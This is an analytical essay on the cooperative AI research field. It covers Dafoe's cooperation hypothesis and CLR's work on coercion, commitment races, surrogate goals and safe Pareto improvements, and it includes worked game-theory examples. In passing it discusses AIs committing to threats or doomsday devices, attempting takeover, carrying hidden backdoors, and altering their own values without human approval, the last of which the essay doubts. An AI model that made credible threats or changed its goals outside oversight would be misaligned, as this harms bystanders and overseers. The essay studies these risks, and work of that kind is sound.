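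Dafoe's later estimate does not contradict the 2020 paper, which was about destruction that actually happened. But anyone deciding whether to spread a dangerous ability has to consider the expected harm, and if the estimate is right, nuclear capabilities did not cancel each other out by that measure. Dafoe instead concluded from the example that the world needs more coordination between great powers. That may be true, and it is a reason to want cooperation, but it does not show that the coercive by-products of cooperation are harmless.

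For gains in coercive skill to cancel out, all sides must also improve at about the same pace, and the targets must be able to make threats in return. The balance between two extortionists doesn't protect a bystander who can't threaten anyone. Clifton's agenda, the subject of the next section, deals with cases where the gains don't cancel out even between parties who both have coercive skill.

### What evolution and history favoured

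Dafoe and colleagues base their empirical argument on the major transitions described in the previous section, and trace the cultural ones up to territorial states and globalisation. At each step, large cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better cooperative abilities will plausibly favour cooperation that is larger, more inclusive and broadly beneficial.

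In theory, cooperators might win in the long run. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015) presents a model in which sharing pays even without any division of labour, because it evens out luck. For example, two farmers might each have a grain store that either doubles or halves every year, with equal chances. A farmer alone has no long-run growth, because the doublings and halvings cancel. If the two pool their grain every year and divide it equally, the pool doubles in a quarter of years and halves in another quarter, which still cancels. In the remaining half, one store doubles while the other halves, and the pool grows by 25%. Its long-run growth is therefore about 12% a year.

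The model also covers members of unequal ability and the question of when a group should admit a newcomer. Suppose a third farmer's store halves every year. This farmer would want to join, but the pool would then shrink by about 7% a year, so the same mechanism that rewards the other two for cooperating also rewards them for keeping the third out.

The historical record is harder to interpret than the model. It overrepresents groups that lasted, since a federation that collapsed within a generation leaves less behind than Rome did. Small and rivalrous ways of life have not disappeared either. Single-celled organisms still vastly outnumber multicellular ones, and parasites live off cooperative bodies of every size. Showing that large-scale cooperation tends to win would require counting the large groups that failed and the small ones that persisted. Dafoe and colleagues don't attempt this,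 and their wording ("seem", "plausibly") is suitably cautious.

Many large groups also grew by force. The Roman Republic built a durable alliance of Italian peoples, and used the soldiers they supplied to conquer the Mediterranean and enslave many of those it defeated. This fits the paper's suggestion that rivalry between groups drove the transitions. But it means the winners were good at both cooperation and coercion, so we can't learn from their success what cooperative ability does by itself. We may still learn something about realistic cases in which the two grow together.

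Cooperation can also be effective without being good for people. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe said that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If so, farming societies outgrew hunter-gatherers for thousands of years while most of their own members were worse off. Globalisation, the last step in the cultural sequence, included the Atlantic slave trade, in which merchants, insurers and governments on several continents cooperated very effectively. People today may be better off because of some of these transitions, but most of the people who suffered during them didn't live to benefit.

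*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which presents an economic model, also gives reason to doubt that larger cooperation has to be more inclusive. It separates two ways AI workers could improve. If they become more competent, in the sense that productivity rises by the same proportion in firms of every size, firms have no reason to grow. If they become better at coordinating, larger firms become worthwhile. Past a certain threshold, which the model calls "supercooperation", a firm staffed only by AI gets cheaper per unit the more it produces. For example, if doubling output raises costs by only 74%, two firms that split a market equally have total costs about 15% higher than one firm serving all of it. In a large market, almost all output goes to firms with enough capacity to supply the whole market. Such a firm would cooperate very well internally, but its customers might face a monopoly.

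### Why the field took a hopeful name

The hypothesis helps explain the field's name. Dafoe and colleagues considered neutral labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction", but objected that none of them conveys the social purpose of the research. They preferred to follow fields such as AI safety and fairness, whose names describe what researchers hope to achieve. Such a name helps outsiders understand what the work is for and reminds researchers of their long-term goals. It also steers researchers away from topics such as two-player chess, which fits under "multi-agent AI" but not under "Cooperative AI". The drawback is that the name is not neutral about the hypothesis. Anyone who rejected the hypothesis could still work on multi-agent AI, but would have less reason to advance cooperative AI.

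The programme also has to add something that would not happen anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin objected that companies will build cooperative skill into AI systems because the systems would be bad at their jobs without it. Dafoe agreed that some of it will come by default, but said the programme is a bet on getting more of it, earlier. He also described a "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which holds that very advanced AI will be so good at cooperating that it solves global coordination problems by itself. If that is true, the field is hardly necessary. As reasons for doubt, Dafoe said that AI systems may have stranger goals than people do and that a hidden backdoor could completely reverse a system's behaviour, so they might find it harder to trust each other than humans do.

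The aspiration also gave researchers something to measure. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a variant of the board game Diplomacy for testing AI systems, intended to make skilled play "differentially globally cooperative". The best outcomes should require little betrayal and few "collusive agreements at the expense of others". This criterion takes account of outsiders to an agreement, whom a bare definition of cooperation leaves out.

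The most visible gain was the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which the Centre for the Governance of AI says on its website resulted from the paper by Dafoe and colleagues. According to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, in 2024 the foundation ran its second summer school, chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants and awarded £657,000 in new grants. The foundation acknowledged that it was too early to report much beyond its activities. It is impossible to know how much of this would have happened if the paper had been called "Open Problems in Multi-Agent AI" instead.

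Researchers who hoped for better cooperation and researchers who feared terrible conflict could both work under the name "cooperative AI". In the issue of the Alignment Newsletter that covered the *Nature* comment, Rohin Shah also summarised recent work by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He described its general theme as cooperative AI with a focus on avoiding s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale.

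It also confused a member of the foundation's staff, who recalls in *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner* finding many different definitions of the field while preparing for the job interview, and later thinking that its list of core abilities sounded dangerous. The staff member still considers these abilities dangerous in the wrong hands, but expects others to develop them anyway. On this view, the field should study the abilities as they emerge and help the beneficial uses get ahead of the harmful ones. This goal is more defensive than the 2020 paper's and depends less on the hypothesis.

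The Cooperative AI Foundation's own wording has become more defensive too. Its first technical report, by Hammond and many coauthors, is titled "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", which adds "risks" to the neutral label that Dafoe and colleagues had rejected. In June 2026 the foundation and its partners, including Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, offered up to $10 million for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* mentions new opportunities for cooperation, but all four of its priority areas concern safety: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, stress tests of identity and reputation systems, and methods of oversight and control.

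## How the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treated coercion and commitment

Clifton counted coercion among the cooperation failures that research on cooperation should solve, alongside war and lasting social dilemmas, whereas Dafoe and colleagues treated it as a possible side effect of such research.

Researchers who regard coercion as a side effect will look for ways to improve cooperation without improving threats, while those who regard it as a failure have to study threats directly, including what makes them believable. People who want to make threats can use the results of that research.

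### Why coercion counts as a failure

Clifton took this view from the study of war, where the puzzle is why countries fight when fighting harms both sides. If two countries knew how a war would end, they could agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid the losses. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep an agreement, they may have private information about their strength and a motive to exaggerate it, or they may want something they can't divide.

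An example from Robert Powell, another political scientist, persuaded Clifton that indivisible prizes are a weaker reason for fighting than they look. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 20, so fighting gives them 40 and 20 on average. If a simulator that both trust picks the winner instead, with the same probabilities, they get 60 and 40 on average. Each country saves 20 without dividing the territory. Trust and private information still matter, because the countries have to agree that the probability is 0.6, and the loser has to hand over the territory while it still has an army.

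In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay found that private information about strength is a much greater obstacle to guaranteeing peace than uncertainty about the other side's costs. A weak country can pretend to be strong, so a settlement has to offer each side what it would expect from war if it were as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose the two countries can now divide the territory, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong countries beat weak ones 80% of the time, and equals have even chances. A strong country then expects to win 65% of the time, so it wants at least 65% of the territory minus its cost of war. Both sides can get that much only if war costs each of them at least 15% of the territory's value, so peace is easier to guarantee when war is more costly.

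Clifton applies the same reasoning to extortion. Carrying out a threat hurts the target, but it also takes the threatener effort and may invite retaliation or prosecution, so both would have been better off if the threat had not been carried out.

Clifton defines cooperation failures as inefficiencies. This definition covers threats that fail but hardly covers successful extortion, because when a victim pays, wealth changes hands and little or nothing is destroyed. Yet Clifton lists coercion among his examples without limiting it to failed threats. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something through threats or force, which includes successful threats.

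### A threat with and without commitment

Clifton describes a game in which a threatener decides whether to make a threat, and the target then gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. For example, the demand might be worth 4, and carrying out the threat might lower the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10.

If neither side can commit, we can solve the game by working backward from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out the threat and nothing by walking away, so it walks away. The target can foresee this, so it refuses, and both get 0. Game theorists call such a solution subgame perfect, meaning that no player's plan includes a move the player would not want to make when the time came.

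The threatener does better if it can remove its own option to walk away, for instance by leaving the decision to a machine that it can't stop. The target now loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses, so it gives in. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied such tactics in settings from nuclear threats to getting in front of a taxi. But the target can also bind itself to refuse. If the threatener finds out in time, it makes no threat. If both bind themselves before either finds out about the other's commitment, the machine carries out the threat.

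The table shows the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target can still give in | Target is committed to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener can still back down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Threatener is committed** | +4, −4 | −1, −10 |

If both players gain the ability to commit and both use it, they can move from the top-left outcome to the bottom-right one and lose a combined 11 points. Equal gains in coercive ability therefore need not cancel out, although Dafoe and colleagues expected that they mostly would. They do cancel out if the target commits first and the threatener notices. The outcome thus depends on who moves first and what each side can see, as well as on how skilled each side is.

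Committing blindly is also less risky for the threatener than for the target when carrying out the threat does the threatener little harm. A threatener who commits without knowing whether the target can still give in gains 4 if it can and loses 1 if it can't, so committing is worthwhile on average unless the chance of refusal is above 80%. A commitment to refuse helps the target only if it deters threateners. If a threatener has committed anyway, refusing leaves the target 6 worse off than giving in. With these payoffs, the target's commitment has to prevent more than 60% of such threats to be worth making.

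Threats can also become credible without a machine. Clifton mentions reputation, which a threatener can build by following through repeatedly, and ordinary human stubbornness. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People typically reject unfair offers even at a loss, and Clifton regards such rejections as equivalent to carrying out the threat in his game. AI systems might behave the same way if people are in charge of them, or if they acquire humanlike habits by training with other agents.

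### Chicken and the race to commit

When both sides can make threats, the situation resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. Clifton gives the crash a far worse payoff than Dafoe and colleagues do.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then prefers swerving (−1) to crashing (−10). Both drivers therefore want to do it first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose writings informed the agenda, called this a commitment race. Clifton worried that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might likewise rush to commit to threats before their rivals do.

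A player can reasonably join such a race. If you expect the other player to commit if you wait, waiting leaves you with −1. Committing now gives you 1, or −10 if the other player commits at the same moment. Committing is therefore better on average if you think the chance of a collision is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. If both players estimate that chance at 10%, both commit and are certain to crash.

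Making the crash worse can make Chicken less dangerous. The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. With Clifton's payoffs, each goes straight 10% of the time, and they crash once in a hundred games. If the crash cost 1,000 instead of 10, each would go straight only once in a thousand games, and the average loss per player would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. This optimistic logic of deterrence requires players who calculate well and know that the other side does too. Clifton was not confident that players would meet these conditions. He did not expect human overseers to generally bargain rationally, and he thought that training methods resembling evolution might give AI systems humanlike bargaining habits.

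Even capable AIs might make incompatible demands if they can't immediately see each other's commitments. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk posted in April 2026, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the two add up to 120%. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but an opponent who knows about this promise has an incentive to demand more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

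In its 2021 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a mild version of the problem with LOLA, a learning algorithm that takes into account how its opponent learns. Separately trained copies cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, they often ended up with a result that was worse for both than another they could have reached. The separate copies stood in for AI systems from different developers, who may each teach their system a reasonable way to cooperate that doesn't fit the other's.

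Transparency can both hinder and encourage commitment races. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But a driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. He leaves open when one effect outweighs the other.

A later model in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives some support for transparency. One player claims resources, and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though the players know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as observation gets noisier. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible when the responder's observations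 are private. This suggests that a shared monitoring system would prevent conflict better than two secret ones. But Wolitzky also found that when both sides make claims, a player gains from having its own claims observed more precisely.

### The agenda's warning about itself

Clifton wrote a five-sentence section on the possible downsides of his research programme. He wrote that the question came up throughout the agenda, and gave two examples.

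One downside is that insights about credible commitment might "increase rather than decrease" the likelihood and effectiveness of compellent threats, which are meant to force someone to do something. In the threat game, for instance, giving machines a better way to bind themselves turns a threat the target could safely ignore into one that earns the threatener a payoff of 4.

Clifton also worries that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good. He cites Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a history of American nuclear strategists, for the argument that some formal work on Cold War strategy did so. His own threat game could mislead in this way, because nobody carries out a threat in its subgame perfect solution. A leader who trusted the model might dismiss a threat from an opponent angry enough to carry it out.

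Clifton concludes that the dangers and limits of progress in this area are a critical subject for research. He doesn't estimate whether the research will do more good than harm, whereas Dafoe and colleagues offered a hypothesis about this. He also doesn't suggest which findings researchers should withhold.

Elsewhere in the agenda, Clifton considers the costs of commitment by asking how much would change if anyone could make any commitment credible. Software that other agents can inspect might come close to allowing this. Societies have helped people make some commitments and not others. Courts enforce contracts, which seems to have made large gains from trade possible, but the law doesn't usually let a threatener ask publicly to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat.

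### Surrogate goals

Clifton looked for "peaceful bargaining strategies", which avoid destructive conflict and which rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to it. In a simple one, an agent threatens to fight only if the other side rejects a particular split, instead of threatening to fight unless it gets the whole prize. Each player's expected payoff in the random equilibrium of Chicken is −0.1, so both do better under any split that gives each a positive amount. But many splits meet that condition, and if one agent commits to an equal split and the other to 60–40 in its own favour, they still fight. Clifton called the idea brittle for this reason, and suggested that agents might commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

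Surrogate goals avoid the need to agree on a split. The target gives its representative, for example an AI system that bargains for it, an extra goal that the target doesn't care about, such as keeping a harmless button from being pressed. The representative reacts to a threat to press the button exactly as it would to a threat against the target's real interests. If pressing the button is slightly easier than doing real harm, the threatener will prefer to threaten to press it.

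Here is the threat game with such a button. Pressing it lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.9. The threatener's payoff again comes first, and the target's payoff reflects its real interests.

| | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the button |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | +4, −4 | +4, −4 |
| **Representative refuses** | −1, −10 | −0.9, 0 |

Whatever the representative does, the threatener gets at least as much by threatening the button. If the representative gives in 70% of the time, then without the surrogate goal the target loses 5.8 on average and the threatener gains 2.5. With the surrogate goal, the target loses 2.8 and the threatener gains 2.53.

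The target still gives in to threats just as often, and the scheme depends on this. If the representative cared less about the button than about the target's real interests, it would refuse more often, and the threatener would go back to threatening those interests. Surrogate goals protect the target when a threat fails, but they do not prevent successful extortion.

Clifton saw several obstacles. Threateners must believe that the representative cares about the button, but advanced AI systems may not have goals that others can easily identify. Developers would also need a way to train the goal into a system. Finally, the representative might reason that it should protect the button with a second surrogate goal, then protect that with a third. Each new goal must be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target could end up conceding far more than with a single surrogate.

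Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate version. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The language model should give in to both threats equally often.

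Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Additional training and a method using three separate prompts both worked much better. In the three-prompt method, the model first checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation. The last prompt does not include the original threat, whose harmlessness might make the model more willing to resist. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for additional training.

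These results cover only half of the proposal. No threatener took part, so the experiments don't show whether one would believe in a surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also several generations old when the paper appeared. In early tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to tell them not to. This weakness is more basic, because a surrogate goal is of little use to a model that gives in whenever someone sounds threatening.

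### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalised surrogate goals into *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. They are "safe" because an agent can know that the change will help without predicting how the bargaining will go.

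In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50% share, while the other insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. A safe Pareto improvement lets both keep their demands and changes only what happens when talks fail, so they don't have to agree on what is fair. Each AI then tries to take over without using the device, which is still a terrible outcome, but both prefer it to doomsday. Powell's simulated war works the same way if the parties bargain as they would have anyway and let the simulator settle any deadlock.

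The main difficulty is that a safety net can encourage risk-taking, as insurance does. If failed talks do less harm, each side has a reason to demand more, and neither will want to join a scheme that makes the other greedier. DiGiovanni discusses two safeguards. The first requires each agent to make the same demands whether or not the other joins. The second, which is stricter, requires each agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no safety net, meets the first requirement but not the second. Researchers don't yet agree on whether the stricter requirement is necessary.

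The main formal result is in DiGiovanni and colleagues' *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They studied agents that can read each other's programs and found conditions under which each agent would choose a safe Pareto improvement out of self-interest. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Clifton's version of Chicken, this would limit each player's loss to 1 instead of 10.

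The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit simultaneously, be able to verify how the other would have acted in situations that never arose, and not expect others to punish them for taking part. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists these assumptions as open problems and says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

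The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* lists safe Pareto improvements as one of the center's two current research streams. Outside the center, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* featured a seminar on the idea in March 2026. But a commenter on the forum copy of the center's agenda asked for a list of concrete scenarios where the idea would help. The commenter had chosen other research for lack of good ways to make progress on this topic.

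DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but fears that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody alive to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, since the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and developers adopt such rules because they don't fully trust its judgement.

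### People outside the bargain

Clifton never mentions collusion or exclusion, the two harms that Dafoe and colleagues discussed first. He explicitly mentions harm to third parties only when he suggests that case studies of extortion might record it. He also asks how agents can cooperate in coalitional games, where some players may team up against others, but he treats this as a technical problem and does not discuss the players left out of the coalition.

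Clifton does consider one group of people who don't bargain for themselves. When AI delegates act for human overseers, a threatener could target either the delegate's own resources or the things its overseer ultimately values, and he thinks the second kind of threat might be much worse. The overseers are still represented in the negotiation, but in the example of the disputed territory, the people who live there have no payoff at all. A simulated war would spare them the fighting, but the model would be the same if the winner planned to expel them.

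Third parties complicate surrogate goals too. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an ordinary threat may affect a third agent when a simple surrogate threat does not, so it is unclear which threats the representative should treat as equivalent. They mention this as a design problem, though sparing bystanders would usually be a benefit.

### One dominant actor

Clifton writes that a single dominant actor seems at first better than several competing ones for reducing cooperation failures, since it has no serious rivals to fight. But he notes that this holds only once the actor has achieved dominance, and that scholars of international relations have long debated which distributions of power are safest. He also asks how anyone could promote a particular distribution without encouraging an arms race.

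All of these qualifications are about conflict. The agenda doesn't discuss what a dominant actor might do to everyone else. In the threat game, a threatener so powerful that nobody dares to refuse gets 4 every time and never has to carry out a threat. If cooperation failure means inefficiency, a tyranny in which everyone obeys would contain none, because nothing is wasted. By contrast, the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists AI-enabled dictatorship as a catastrophe in its own right, next to human extinction and disempowerment.

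Dominance could also be dangerous by the standards of people who care most about preventing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 update listed a desire to harm others for its own sake as one cause of conflict. It suggested that some kinds of training might produce this desire, for instance by rewarding agents for punishing others or for showing that they will accept losses to win a dispute. A single dominant actor would have no rivals whose commitments could conflict with its own or whose strength it could misjudge, but nobody could stop it if it wanted to cause harm.

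## Why some researchers aimed to avoid conflict rather than maximise cooperation

Clifton and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wanted to prevent the worst conflicts between AI systems, while Dafoe and colleagues wanted as much beneficial cooperation as possible. CLR gave three reasons in the preface to Clifton's agenda in December 2019 and in its update of March 2021: conflict could cause suffering on an enormous scale, people with very different values can agree to oppose it, and preventing it should be easier than also securing everything else people want from cooperation. CLR's experiments suggest a further reason, though this is an inference, which is that "maximise cooperation" could mean more than one goal in many situations.

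### Threats as a source of suffering

In the preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that s-risks could arise through malevolence, by accident or in the course of conflict. It was most worried about conflict, especially threats. It wrote that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people with AI's help, "against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

The preface doesn't explain why threats should lead to suffering in particular, but the reason is probably that a threatener chooses a harm the target badly wants to avoid. If the target cares about the suffering of others, threatening to make others suffer is effective, and the more the target cares, the more the threatener can demand. An AI system that is indifferent to people could therefore have a reason to hurt them on purpose. Rohin Shah made a similar point in a comment on the preface. He saw few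 plausible paths to s-risks, because an indifferent AI would have no particular use for suffering people as opposed to dead ones, and he thought conflict and threats were the most likely exceptions.

The choice between promoting cooperation and preventing conflict depends partly on how bad one thinks a catastrophic conflict would be. Suppose that without further research, AI systems will mostly neither fight nor cooperate much, an outcome valued at 0, while full cooperation would be worth 10. One research programme raises the chance of full cooperation by 10 percentage points, and another lowers the chance of a catastrophic conflict by 1 point. If the conflict would be worth −10, the cooperation programme adds 1 to the expected value and the conflict programme adds 0.1. If it would be worth −1,000, the conflict programme adds 10. The two are equally good at −100. People who agree on every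 probability can therefore choose different programmes if they disagree about how much worse extreme suffering is than a missed opportunity.

CLR also had trouble defining s-risks. Its original definition required more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. One commenter pointed out that a fairly successful humanity might meet this definition just by settling many planets with as much suffering each as Earth has today. Another noted that an intergalactic civilisation would meet it by using 0.01% of its resources to run simulations that contain suffering. CLR changed the definition to require that an s-risk be large relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. This suits the argument about threats better, because under the original definition growth could cause an s-risk without any conflict.

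### Who else would want to prevent conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hoped that its research would also appeal to people who don't give suffering special weight. As Clifton explained in the 2021 update for CLR, a catastrophic conflict could wipe out humanity, make other disasters more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. The update calls making powerful AI systems more cooperative "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". Dafoe and colleagues could have made the same claim, and it seems inconsistent with the idea that CLR opposed the goal of more cooperation.

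The agenda had broad appeal partly because of its author's choice of topics. When a reader of the preface asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals, the author replied that it definitely changes priorities, but that he had tried to choose topics that matter especially for s-risks and are also valuable to other people in the field. As an example of a concern that might be more salient to people focused on s-risks, he said that an attempt to give AI human values might narrowly miss and produce something very bad.

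The same reader worried that adding an ethical view to a project can exclude potential partners, and imagined an AI developer who eats meat and wants factory farming to spread into space. This developer would have good reason to help prevent a war between AI systems, but might not want to join a campaign against suffering. For this reason, preventing conflict is a better basis for a coalition than preventing s-risks.

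Shah thought the agenda made sense for someone who considers s-risks overwhelmingly worse than extinction. For everyone else, he expected other technical safety research to do more good because it could directly address the danger of AI systems acting without regard for people, which he considered more likely and easier to work on. A commenter objected that many safety plans rely on people supervising AI systems, so the conditions under which people come to believe an AI's commitments matter under almost any moral view. Shah still didn't recommend the work, but he revised his published opinion to say that it could be quite important for research on strategy.

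Clifton conceded part of this in 2021, writing that work on catastrophic conflict is more clearly important to people focused on preventing the worst outcomes than to most others who care about the long-term future. The argument from broad appeal therefore gives many people a reason to welcome the research, but fewer a reason to do it themselves.

### Whether preventing the worst is easier

Clifton argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting all the other things we want. Anything that achieves both goals also prevents catastrophic conflict, so preventing conflict alone can't be harder.

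He gave two counterarguments. First, the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict might be to work on cooperation or alignment in general. Better ways to verify promises, for example, might prevent more wars than research on war would. Second, once AI systems no longer do what people want, preventing conflict between them might be harder than keeping them aligned would have been.

The argument compares how hard two goals are to reach, but a researcher has to compare what another year of work on each would achieve. Clifton addressed this by pointing to neglectedness. He knew of very little technical work outside CLR on preventing the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering, and concluded that trying the direct approach would at least show whether it was promising. That is a good reason for a few people to try it, but the reason gets weaker as more people do.

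### When several outcomes count as cooperation

The further reason comes from bargaining. It is obvious what cooperation means in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but less so in this version of Bach or Stravinsky, the game about choosing a concert:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

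Bach gives the highest total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less, since both players get 2, while Bach gives one of them only 1. Tossing a coin to choose gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of these payoffs is the highest, 4.5 instead of 4. Economists have defended all three rules. Each picks a different outcome, and all are impartial, in that it doesn't matter who is called Player 1. An instruction to "maximise cooperation" doesn't specify which rule to use.

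Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call such rules welfare functions. They don't consider every efficient outcome equally reasonable. If the players can get either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial rule favours the second outcome, even though Player 2 does slightly better there. But in many games, impartial rules still leave several candidate outcomes. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems*, was one of the paper's six authors.

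*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, has the clearest numbers on the LOLA experiment from the previous section. The researchers trained 40 pairs of agents to play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly. Each agent chose its move based on both agents' moves in the previous round. The agents in each pair trained together, and nearly all pairs settled on an efficient pattern: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them.

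Stastny and colleagues then formed 40 new pairs at random from agents trained in different runs. They also tested a version of tit-for-tat that follows a given welfare function and punishes a partner that defects from it. Some of these agents maximised total payoff, while others also penalised inequality. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA, trained together** | 2.69 | 1.34 |
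| **LOLA, trained separately** | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| **Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both maximise the total** | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| **Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both penalise inequality** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Tit-for-tat, trained separately, one of each** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the LOLA agents separately cut their payoff by about half. On average, they would have done better by giving in completely. Player 1 gets 2 from always going to Stravinsky, and Player 2 gets 1 from always going to Bach, both more than the separately trained agents got. They probably did badly because each had learned to punish departures from the pattern it was used to. This did no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the agents had learned to cooperate.

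The tit-for-tat agents did well when they shared a welfare function. When their welfare functions differed, one kept choosing Bach and the other kept choosing Stravinsky, so both got nothing even though each was trying to cooperate by a reasonable standard.

This shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The researchers chose a game in which every mismatch scores zero, and the agents couldn't discuss what to do. Clifton himself called the LOLA result unsurprising. More recent evidence from language models suggests a smaller effect. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests language models on one-off versions of several classic games. Models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff less often against a different model than against a copy of themselves. The average difference was 6 points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. The same outcomes were also usually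 best under all three of the benchmark's welfare functions, so the choice of welfare function matters less in some sets of games than in Bach or Stravinsky.

### The price of flexibility

An obvious remedy is to build agents that accept more than one rule. In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues tried a protocol in which each agent announces the welfare functions it is willing to follow. If the two lists overlap, the protocol picks a shared rule at random. Otherwise each agent follows its own favourite. The payoffs were:

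| | Player 2 accepts either rule | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts either rule** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players are flexible, they do well. But Player 1 can then gain 1 point by insisting on its favourite rule, and Player 2 can gain 0.5 points by doing the same. If both insist, they get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, so the remedy for disagreement gives each player a reason to commit to a rule before the other does.

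Stastny and colleagues argue in the later paper that this trade-off is fundamental. Suppose each player insists on its favourite outcome and punishes deviations enough to make them unprofitable. Neither player can then do better than give in to the other, which would get Player 1 a payoff of 2 or Player 2 a payoff of 1. An agent that wants to do better against many different partners has to be more accommodating, which lets stubborn partners exploit it.

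Flexibility can still help a lot. The paper also describes a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins require both agents but benefit one of them more, so an agent that dislikes inequality expects the disadvantaged player to take an extra coin now and then. Agents sometimes mistook this for defection and punished it. On a scale where 1 is the best result by some welfare function, one pairing of an agent that maximised the total with one that penalised inequality scored only 0.12. When the agent that maximised the total accepted either rule, the score rose to 0.91. When only the other agent was flexible, it rose to 0.69. (With the players' roles reversed, even two inflexible agents scored 0.92, so disagreement about rules doesn't always lead to failure.)

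All the welfare functions rank the outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky where both players get zero as the worst. People who disagree about which deal is best can therefore still agree to avoid those outcomes. This is the best technical argument for CLR's choice of goal, although it is a reconstruction and does not appear in the early documents.

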